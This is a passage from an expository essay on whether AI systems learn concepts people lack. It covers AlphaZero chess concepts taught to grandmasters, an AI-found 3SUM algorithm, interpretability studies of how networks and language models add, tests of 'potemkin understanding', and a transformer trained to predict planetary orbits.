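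The novelty filter measures what appears in human games, which is not quite the same as what people know. Players may know an idea but avoid it because it is risky or hard to carry out against the clock. The researchers also selected concepts for teachability, so we can't infer from the remaining ones how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The rejected candidates may have been too hard, or may have contained nothing to learn.

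### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

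| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent to 47 percent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, let Black chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. This apparently pointless detour weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later White can give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade of nine points for six. White comes out better because the pawn is on h6, and would otherwise be lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards.

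Chess players already know each part of this plan, such as provoking a weakness or sacrificing a queen, and anyone who follows the moves can see why they work. Schut and colleagues find it hard to state what this puzzle has in common with the others that fit the same vector. They suggest that the concept involves using tactical threats for long-term aims and often improves the placement of the pieces, but they admit that this may not capture it. The grandmaster commented on particular moves and called one of them "not natural".

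So the grandmasters seem to have learned to predict AlphaZero's choices somewhat better, and could follow its reasons in each position, even though no one could translate the concept. This is close to what Cappelen and Dever mean by integration, where people acquire a content they had no expression for. Many human skills are similar, such as that of a wine taster who reliably recognises a grape variety but is very bad at describing it.

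The evidence is thin, though, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the study a proof of concept. Only four players took part, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned more generally that AlphaZero tends to play odd-looking moves, although people at this level look for such moves anyway. When the researchers taught the machine student, they controlled for this by also training it on random positions for comparison. The equivalent control for humans would have been a second group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, but few players of world-champion strength are available.

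Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim describe these concepts as "alien, but learnable". Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "alien" only for concepts that people can't learn.

### Proofs that people rewrote

Mathematics is a stricter test than chess, because a proof must include the reasons for its conclusion. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) presents an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered. One of the problems it speeds up is 3SUM, which is to decide whether three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n², and decades of work had barely improved on it, so researchers had built a theory on the hypothesis that nobody could reduce the exponent. The new algorithm refutes the hypothesis by reducing the exponent to 1.9992. For a million numbers, that would save about 1 percent of the time, but overhead that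 the exponent doesn't reflect would far outweigh the saving.

Claude found a working combination of existing ideas in an area the experts knew well. 3SUM reduces to computing selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. The new algorithm takes a method for multiplying such matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, based on a 1981 identity of Arnold Schönhage's, and skips the steps that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. People had also devised the reductions, mostly as evidence that the problems were hard.

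That description comes from a paper that two experts had worked to simplify, so it doesn't show how strange the argument looked when they first saw it. They also left out some slightly faster algorithms, generated with Claude, because these were much more complicated, so readers see only the part of the machine's work that the experts found worth explaining.

Others soon made it simpler still. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, accept weaker exponents in return for a shorter argument, which rests on a version of Schönhage's identity. Suppose we want p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. Set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂, and choose any numbers x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and y₃. For each j from 1 to 3, compute

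(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ,

add up the three results and subtract (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃). What remains is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂.

For example, let p₁ = 2, p₂ = 3, q₁ = 4 and q₂ = 5, so the answer should be 8 + 15 = 23. Then q₃ = −9. With every x and y equal to 1, the three results are 14, 22 and −7, which add up to 29. Subtracting 2 × 3 leaves 23.

This replaces two multiplications with seven, but the x's and y's can be chosen freely, and Karingula and Lovett choose them so that many entries of the matrix product share the first six. Each shared product is used in k entries, where k can be made large, so each entry needs on average one multiplication of its own plus 6/k shared ones. With k = 100, that is 1.06 multiplications per entry, where the direct method needs 2. Applying the same trick to blocks within blocks multiplies the reduction, and tracking only the wanted entries avoids computing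 the full product.

A patient reader can check the identity with school algebra. This is full understanding by mechanism of the algorithm the machine produced. AI also helped with the simplification. Karingula and Lovett directed the work and refined the proof, but a large group of AI agents explored alternative strategies and possible simplifications for them, and they worked on the text with ChatGPT and Codex. Their paper shows that people can understand the result once it is presented well, but it doesn't show that people could have found such a presentation unaided.

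Even experts can misjudge whether a machine's ideas are new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had instead found existing papers that were unknown to Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of the problems.

Proofs are also a special kind of output because a mathematician accepts one only if each step follows by rules she already has. A successful proof therefore has to be translatable, at least one step at a time. Claude also verified the main 3SUM results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. That check would have established the theorem even if nobody had followed the argument, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams explained it anyway. Even the most careful explanation of why the theorem is true doesn't show how the model found the proof,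 or whether the model's activations contained anything like Schönhage's identity before it wrote one down.

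## How networks add numbers

Unlike a proof, the answer to a sum doesn't include the reasoning behind it. The digits "95" could come from column addition, a memorised table or a method not taught in schools. Researchers have looked inside networks to find out which method the networks use.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the most complete account in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the networks behind language models, to add whole numbers modulo 113. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock on which 0 follows 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network was trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and at first only memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through these pairs, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 percent, so it must have learned a general method.

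The method places numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. For each number a, the network's embedding contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of the point at angle wa, where

w = 2πk / 113

and k is the number of laps it takes to count from 0 to 113. The network then combines the coordinates for a and b into those for their sum, in line with two identities from school trigonometry:

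cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here only when c is the right answer. The network needs no separate step for sums above 112, because a full turn leads back to the start.

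For a smaller example, take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with k = 1. Each step is a seventh of a turn, so 5 is at 257 degrees, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 is at 206 degrees, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give

(−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22,

(−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97.

The point (−0.22, 0.97) is at 103 degrees, which is the position of 2. This is correct because 5 + 4 is 9, which is 2 more than 7. The scores show why it helps a network to use more than one value of k.

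| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Total for k = 1 and k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 |

With 113 numbers and k = 1, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The trained network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the scores.

Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the network's scores with this sum made the predictions slightly better. When they deleted the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, and when they deleted all the others, it improved a little.

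Other networks learn related methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures uses the same identities. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. Knowing how one network adds is therefore not enough to know how another does.

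### Helices in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found circles in three mid-sized language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, although circles are less obviously useful for ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap around. The models correctly answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent, respectively, of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

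Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the activation for a number a as a mixture of nine quantities. One is a itself, and the others are

cos(2πa / T) and sin(2πa / T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A point that moves along a line while going round a circle traces a helix. On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position, so a number's position on this circle gives its last digit. The circle with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

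To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers replaced the model's activation for one number with its activation for another. For example, if the prompt is 20 + 31 and the activation at "20" is replaced with the activation for 45, the score for 76 should rise. Across many such pairs, inserting the full activation raised the new answer's score by 8.34 points at the best layer. Inserting only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21 points, or 86 percent as much, while a polynomial fit with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09.

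In GPT-J, attention copies the helices for a and b to the final position. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted formulas to the inputs of the most important 1 percent of neurons, the network's computing units. When they replaced the real inputs with these formulas, the model kept about 75 percent of its performance.

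They showed that the helices for a and b go in and the helix for a + b comes out, but they could only conjecture that trigonometric identities connect them. The helix also explains less of other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, its best effect was 5.16 points, compared with 7.86 for the full activation.

### One method or many rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large set of simple rules in individual neurons, rather than a single method. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama-3-8B responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron identifies the answer, 158, but together they give it the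 highest score.

The parts of the network that Nikankin and colleagues identified reproduced 96 percent of its performance on average across the four basic operations. This shows that they found the right parts, but it doesn't test their description of what those parts do. The evidence for the description is that an automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to a rule that people can state. The matching criterion was fairly loose, requiring only about 60 percent overlap between a neuron's strongest responses and the cases the rule covers. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the relevant problems from 95 percent to an average of 66 percent, and lowered it less on other problems.

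The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to even answers follows a rule, but its activity is also a wave with a period of 2. Similarly, a neuron for answers ending in 5 has a period of 10. The neuron for answers between 150 and 180 is harder to describe as a wave, because a neuron with a period of 100 would also respond to answers between 50 and 80. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features, but think these are only part of the mechanism.

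Researchers still dispute whether the neurons are independent rules or parts of one calculation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found evidence for a single calculation in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They identified 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in the layer, and sorted them into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron pushes the activation in some direction on the circle for its period. The pushes in a group add up to an angle that points to the answer on that circle, although each neuron alone resembles one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules.

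No small circle is enough by itself to identify a number. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains that 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19 on the circle with a period of 5, but that all four have different positions on the circle with a period of 20. The small circles help the model separate the answer from nearby numbers. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons that distinguish odd from even, the model gave more probability to the wrong numbers on either side of the answer.

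Switching off all 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 percent, and most of the new errors came when both numbers were large, perhaps because the search had missed neurons with longer periods. So both accounts can be true of this layer. It is less clear whether they can be reconciled for whole models, or for multiplication and division.

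### Weekdays and months

Days of the week wrap around, so a language model might add them the way the small network adds numbers. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days in order around one circle and the months around another. They also gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, even though it also represents days and months in circles.

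The intervention moved the starting day to a different point on the circle and set everything else in the activation to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation. This suggests, but does not prove, that the models add by moving around the circle.

Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14. It does this with the same neurons it uses for ordinary sums, then converts 14 to February in later layers. They showed this by copying the part of the activation that holds the result from a month problem into an ordinary sum. In over 60 percent of cases the model then output the expected number, such as 14, or that number plus 100, and it never output a month.

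The same experiment helps locate some of the model's mistakes. On month problems that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong, such as finding the month twenty months after October (10 + 20 = 30), the copied activation still produced the correct sum 63 percent of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month, which nobody could tell from the wrong answer alone.

Engels and colleagues' experiment is still valid, although it used different models. Their intervention changed which day the calculation started from, and the circle does carry that information. The experiment didn't show that the calculation itself is a rotation.

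They had also suggested that the circle represents time continuously, because "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a clock time moved a day's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by a similar amount. Pushing the activation halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally strong push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. The days therefore look more like seven separate positions than points on a continuous ring, though this may be because there are only seven days to represent.

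### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to approximate the model's computation with more readable features, and followed how these features affect one another. They found two parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding a number near 57 leads to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to one for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 works like an entry in a memorised table and leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

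This procedure needs no carrying. In column addition, 6 + 9 makes 15, and forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85 instead of 95. The rough estimate already includes that ten because it treats 36 and 59 as whole quantities. The estimate can be off by any amount less than 5, and the nearest number with the right last digit will still be the answer.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They had also traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation, and found the same features as when it was given the sum alone. In their view, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process that gave it no insight into its own method.

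The reply therefore accurately describes how people add, but not how the model did. That doesn't make it a lie, since there is no sign that the model could have reported its real procedure. Similarly, someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 may explain it as 7 × 7 plus another 7, though she did no such calculation.

The explanation also came after the answer, so it can't have produced the answer. If the model had written out the columns first, the carried 1 would have been in the text, and later steps could have used it. A chain of thought might be a better guide to how a model reached an answer than an explanation it gives afterwards, but researchers would still need to test whether the answer depends on the written steps.

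This is a single example, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They could have missed a third path that does carry the 1. Even without such a path, the reply is partly right, because the model uses a memorised result for 6 + 9, as most people do.

The evidence that the model uses the feature for 6 + 9 is stronger, because that feature is also active where nobody asked for a sum. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where each volume's year of publication is its number plus 1959. The feature was active just before the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the model output 1998. The feature meets the definition of a concept because the model applies it to new cases and uses it in computation.

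Longer sums make carrying harder to avoid. People work from right to left, but a model writes the first digit of the answer first. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that models anticipate carries by looking one digit ahead. That isn't enough for 147 + 255, where the tens add up to 9, so whether the answer starts with 3 or 4 depends on the ones. The rule works fairly well for two numbers but fails for longer lists, where carries are more complicated. *Close enough?* (2026) describes another account, by Wen and co-workers, in which noise pushes an internal carry signal across a digit boundary and makes a digit wrong by one. In both cases, knowing the mechanism lets people predict which sums a model is likely to get wrong.

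### Familiar mathematics in an unfamiliar role

None of these procedures requires a concept that people lack. "Ends in 5" and "near 92" are ordinary descriptions, and many people learn the trigonometric identities at school, though nobody uses them to add 36 and 59. The usual way of adding is still somewhat similar, because it relies on decimal notation, in which the last digit repeats every 10 and the last two digits repeat every 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal notation is itself a kind of helix.

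The small network groups numbers in stranger ways. On its circle with k = 14, eight steps make almost exactly one lap, so numbers eight apart, such as 3, 11, 19 and 27, lie close together. People have no word for this grouping and no need for one, but anyone can learn the rule, as they can with "grue".

Some of the unfamiliar structure also comes from the way software divides numbers into tokens. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that this division determines whether circles appear in models trained on addition from scratch. If the answer takes several tokens, the model has to compute each one as a sum modulo 1000, which leads it to use circles. If the answer fits in one token, other strategies also work, and which one the model learns depends partly on the training algorithm.

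A method can also look alien because researchers analysed it the wrong way. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use a messy mixture of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to a form of analysis suited to addition. When the numbers are arranged as powers of a single number, the frequencies become few and clear. The network multiplies by adding exponents, as people once did with tables of logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7.

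People understand the mechanism of the small addition network almost completely. For language models, they know the main quantities and many of the neurons involved, but much less about how one step produces the next. Nikankin and colleagues' procedure left 9 percent of the important neurons unclassified, and they found no clear pattern in the unclassified neurons they inspected. These neurons might follow rules people have no concept for, or they might look as simple as the multiplication network once someone finds the right way to arrange the numbers.

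## Right answers without the expected concept: definitions and planetary orbits

Researchers looked inside neural networks to learn how they add, but most people see only a model's answers. When a model defines a haiku correctly, they tend to assume that it has the concept, as they would with a person. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption depends on a fact about people that may not be true of models.

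### Why a few questions are enough for people

A teacher can judge whether a student understands a concept by asking a few questions, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, a student who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make the same mistake with every haiku, so one well-chosen question will reveal it.

Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

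f: X → {0, 1}

that gives 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone S is a minimal set of strings for which the following holds:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who gets the keystone right therefore has the concept. But a model's interpretation may lie outside F_h. If it agrees with f* on the whole keystone but differs elsewhere, the model has potemkin understanding. The term comes from the villages of Russian legend that were only façades.

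For example, suppose people only ever interpret "haiku" in the first three ways below.

| Interpretation of "haiku" | Accepts a frog poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables? | Accepts a sonnet about snow? |
|---|---|---|
| Three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | No | No |
| Three lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | Yes | No |
| Any three lines | Yes | No |
| Three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, or any poem about snow | No | Yes |

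For people, the frog poem is a keystone by itself, because only those with the correct interpretation reject it. A model with the fourth interpretation also rejects it, but accepts the sonnet.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as their keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme; 9 concepts from game theory, such as Pareto optimality; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2 percent of the definitions right. For each concept it had defined correctly, a model then had to classify examples, generate new ones that met extra conditions, and edit texts so that they became, or stopped being, examples.

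To measure incoherence, the researchers also had a model produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked it in a separate query whether each one was an example. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on the three tasks and, in the last column, how often the model contradicted itself.

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing | Contradicting itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
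| Llama-3.3 | 29 | 43 | 36 | 10 |
| Claude-3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Gemini-2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 38 | 36 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 | 7 |
| Overall | 28 | 40 | 40 | 11 |

The overall figure for contradictions includes two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, whose rates were 8 and 2 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent in the first and last columns, so the researchers doubled those figures in their own tables to make guessing score 1. The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that doubling makes the numbers look bigger and makes them harder to interpret. But its corrected table also halves the rates for generating and editing, which the researchers had not doubled.

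The incoherence test helps distinguish two explanations of the errors. A model might have a consistent concept that differs from the human one, or no consistent concept at all. GPT-4o contradicted itself on almost a third of its own examples, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent concept. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself but misclassified 24 percent of the examples.

R1's errors were unevenly distributed, which makes it less clear that R1 has consistent concepts of its own. It misclassified 9 percent of the game theory examples and 41 percent of the psychological bias examples. The bias examples came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists. Whether a stranger's complaint about his girlfriend shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of judgement. R1's own examples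 were probably also clearer than the Reddit posts, so it would have been easier for R1 to classify them consistently.

### An example about cousins

Mancoridis and colleagues also devised an automatic test. In this test, a model that has answered an exam question correctly writes related questions, answers them and grades its answers. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people with the same great-grandparents but different grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about someone at a family reunion who says, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers."

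Her father's grandfather and the listener's mother's grandfather were brothers. These men are the great-grandfathers of the two people, who therefore share great-great-grandparents and are third cousins. Claude gave this answer but marked it wrong when grading it.

Across nine models, the grade differed from the expected grade 31 percent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding. They reason that a model misunderstands the concept if it either gives a wrong answer or rejects a right one, and that the test does not catch wrong answers the model accepts. However, models also had to introduce a subtle error into an answer and then grade the result. The test would count a model as misunderstanding the concept if it failed to introduce a real error and then correctly approved the answer.

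### Would people pass?

Nobody gave the same tests to people. The blog post points out that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this objection by simulating a stricter keystone that required several correct classifications as well as a correct definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples.

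Some tasks were also much harder than giving a definition. One was to construct a game with three options per player, a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and no repeated payoffs. An economist who understands Pareto optimality well might need pencil and paper to do this. Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every time they tried to construct a game, although Gemini failed only 18 percent of the time when it wrote examples of psychological biases. These rates are imprecise because each model generated only one example per concept.

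Millière and Rathkopf's distinction between competence and performance suggests that something other than a missing concept may cause such failures. For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, produced words that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. People also find it easier to notice a bad rhyme than to find a good one, though most would not submit the bad one. A model that learned from written text may also have trouble with how words sound.

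Language models that learn in training that A is B can fail to infer that B is A. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that models reverse these relations easily when the prompt supplies the facts, so the problem lies in how they store facts in training. The survey concludes that models' understanding in use is "real but uneven".

The models in the Potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025, so its error rates don't describe current models. A related study, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), asked models to judge definitions rather than write them. The researchers had expected models to be very good at recognising correct definitions. Models noticed when a term appeared in the wrong context, but when the context was right they judged definitions unreliably and rejected some correct ones. Although this study isn't a replication,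 it gives another reason not to conclude from one kind of success that a model has the whole concept.

The argument about keystones doesn't depend on high error rates. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, a test designed for people needs new evidence that it works on models. The results provide some understanding by prediction for the models tested, since a correct definition was a poor guide to what a model would do next.

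### A network that predicts orbits

Physics offers a cleaner test because it doesn't require judging whether a Reddit post shows a bias. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planet would go. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also acts on cannonballs and pendulums. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits has also learned Newton's mechanics.

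They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins, so that a planet's position became two tokens, and the network learned to predict the next token. On orbits outside its training data, the network's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet would stay where it was. It was still about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

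Good predictions of orbits don't show that the network uses Newton's mechanics, because Kepler's ellipses give good predictions too. Vafa (2025) uses "world model" to mean an account of the underlying states that produce the data. He explained in a thread about the study that such a model should carry over to many tasks, while predictions serve one.

### The inductive bias probe

A learner that sees only a few cases has to guess the rest, and its inductive bias is its tendency to guess one way rather than another. Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe uses a network's guesses to find out which inputs the network treats as alike, unlike the probes described earlier, which read information off the activations.

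1. Choose a world model to test for, which assigns each input to a state. In Newton's mechanics, the state of an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies.
2. Create many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state.
3. Train a separate copy of the network on each dataset D.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs. The prediction for input x by the copy trained on D is m_D(x).
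5. Measure how similar the predictions for two inputs are across all the copies:

   I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = − average over D of (m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ))².

6. Calculate the same quantity for an oracle, a simple predictor that receives the true states, and compare the two.

A value of 0 means the copies always treat the two inputs alike, and lower values mean they treat them differently. The probe doesn't score individual predictions as right or wrong, because many functions of the state are compatible with a small dataset.

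Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to a much simpler world, a corridor with five positions. Everyone starts at position 1, R means a step to the right, and L means a step to the left. The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, while RR ends at position 3. Suppose each dataset labels every position 0 or 1 at random, and four copies of a network make these predictions:

| | R (position 2) | RRL (position 2) | RR (position 3) |
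|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predictions for R and RRL differ in one copy out of four, so I = −0.25. A network that generalised by position would score 0, because both routes end at position 2. The predictions for R and RR differ in two copies, so I = −0.5, which is typical for different positions with random labels. This network distinguishes positions 2 and 3, but doesn't fully treat the two routes as equivalent.

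Real transformers had the same problem. On the five-position corridor, the transformer always predicted a legal move as its top choice, but it scored only 0.48 out of 1 for treating sequences that lead to the same position alike. On the board game Othello, it scored 0.70 for treating sequences that lead to the same board alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards.

This is partly because the networks tended to group boards that have the same legal next moves. That grouping is enough to predict a legal move, though not to answer every question about the board. People can easily state it, but they wouldn't expect it from a player who knows the position.

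The trained Othello transformer did no better than an untrained one on the probe, but it had still learned something useful about the board. When both learned to predict which colour had more pieces, the trained one was right 96 percent of the time and the untrained one 75 percent. A network can therefore carry over a good deal of information about the board without generalising strictly by board position.

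For orbits, Vafa and colleagues created 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The adapted networks often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states. They did not generalise in a way that matched Newton's mechanics.

### The laws that came out

A more direct test was to adapt the orbit network to predict gravitational force, which according to Newton is

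F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network first learned from the true forces at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

The researchers then trained the network on forces from thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They repeated the search on five samples of the network's predictions and called each sample a galaxy.

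| Sample | Formula found for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas don't include the distance. For comparison, the researchers gave the true states to a simple predictor that based each answer on the two most similar cases it had seen. The same search recovered Newton's law from that predictor's answers in all five samples.

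Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it failed to follow Newton's law. When predictions are poor, many formulas may fit them about equally badly, and the search could choose a different one each time, even if the network calculates nothing like the cosine of a cosine.

The simple predictor also had an advantage in the comparison because it received the masses. A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network couldn't infer a planet's mass from its path. The researchers reduced this problem by revealing the force at two points in each test system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, whose paths carry information about the masses. This time the search returned m₁/eʳ,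 which correctly decreases with distance but is still the wrong formula.

### Too small a model?

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects that the term "foundation model" is misleading for this network, which is about 10,000 times smaller than the largest language models. A larger model might succeed where this one failed.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at 10 of them. They had to predict the force at the other positions, but the prompt called the force values "outcomes" and didn't mention force. Most of their predictions were poor. Symbolic regression found simpler formulas for these predictions than for the orbit network's, but it didn't find Newton's law.

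The task looks manageable for someone who thinks of the inverse-square law. In the sample prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) at step 2, so r² is 728.3, and the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. At step 449 it is at (−20.28, −15.66), so r² is 656.5. Since the masses stay the same, the missing outcome should be

2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × 728.3 / 656.5 = 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

Newton's law appeared many times in the training data of all three models, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied or to carry out the calculation. This resembles the gap between defining a concept and using it more than it resembles the orbit network's failure, because that network wasn't trained on any physics text. But the test was small and had no human comparison. The models are also now more than a year old, so the test doesn't show what a current model would do, especially one that can write and run a program to test possible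 formulas.

### Kepler's model instead of Newton's

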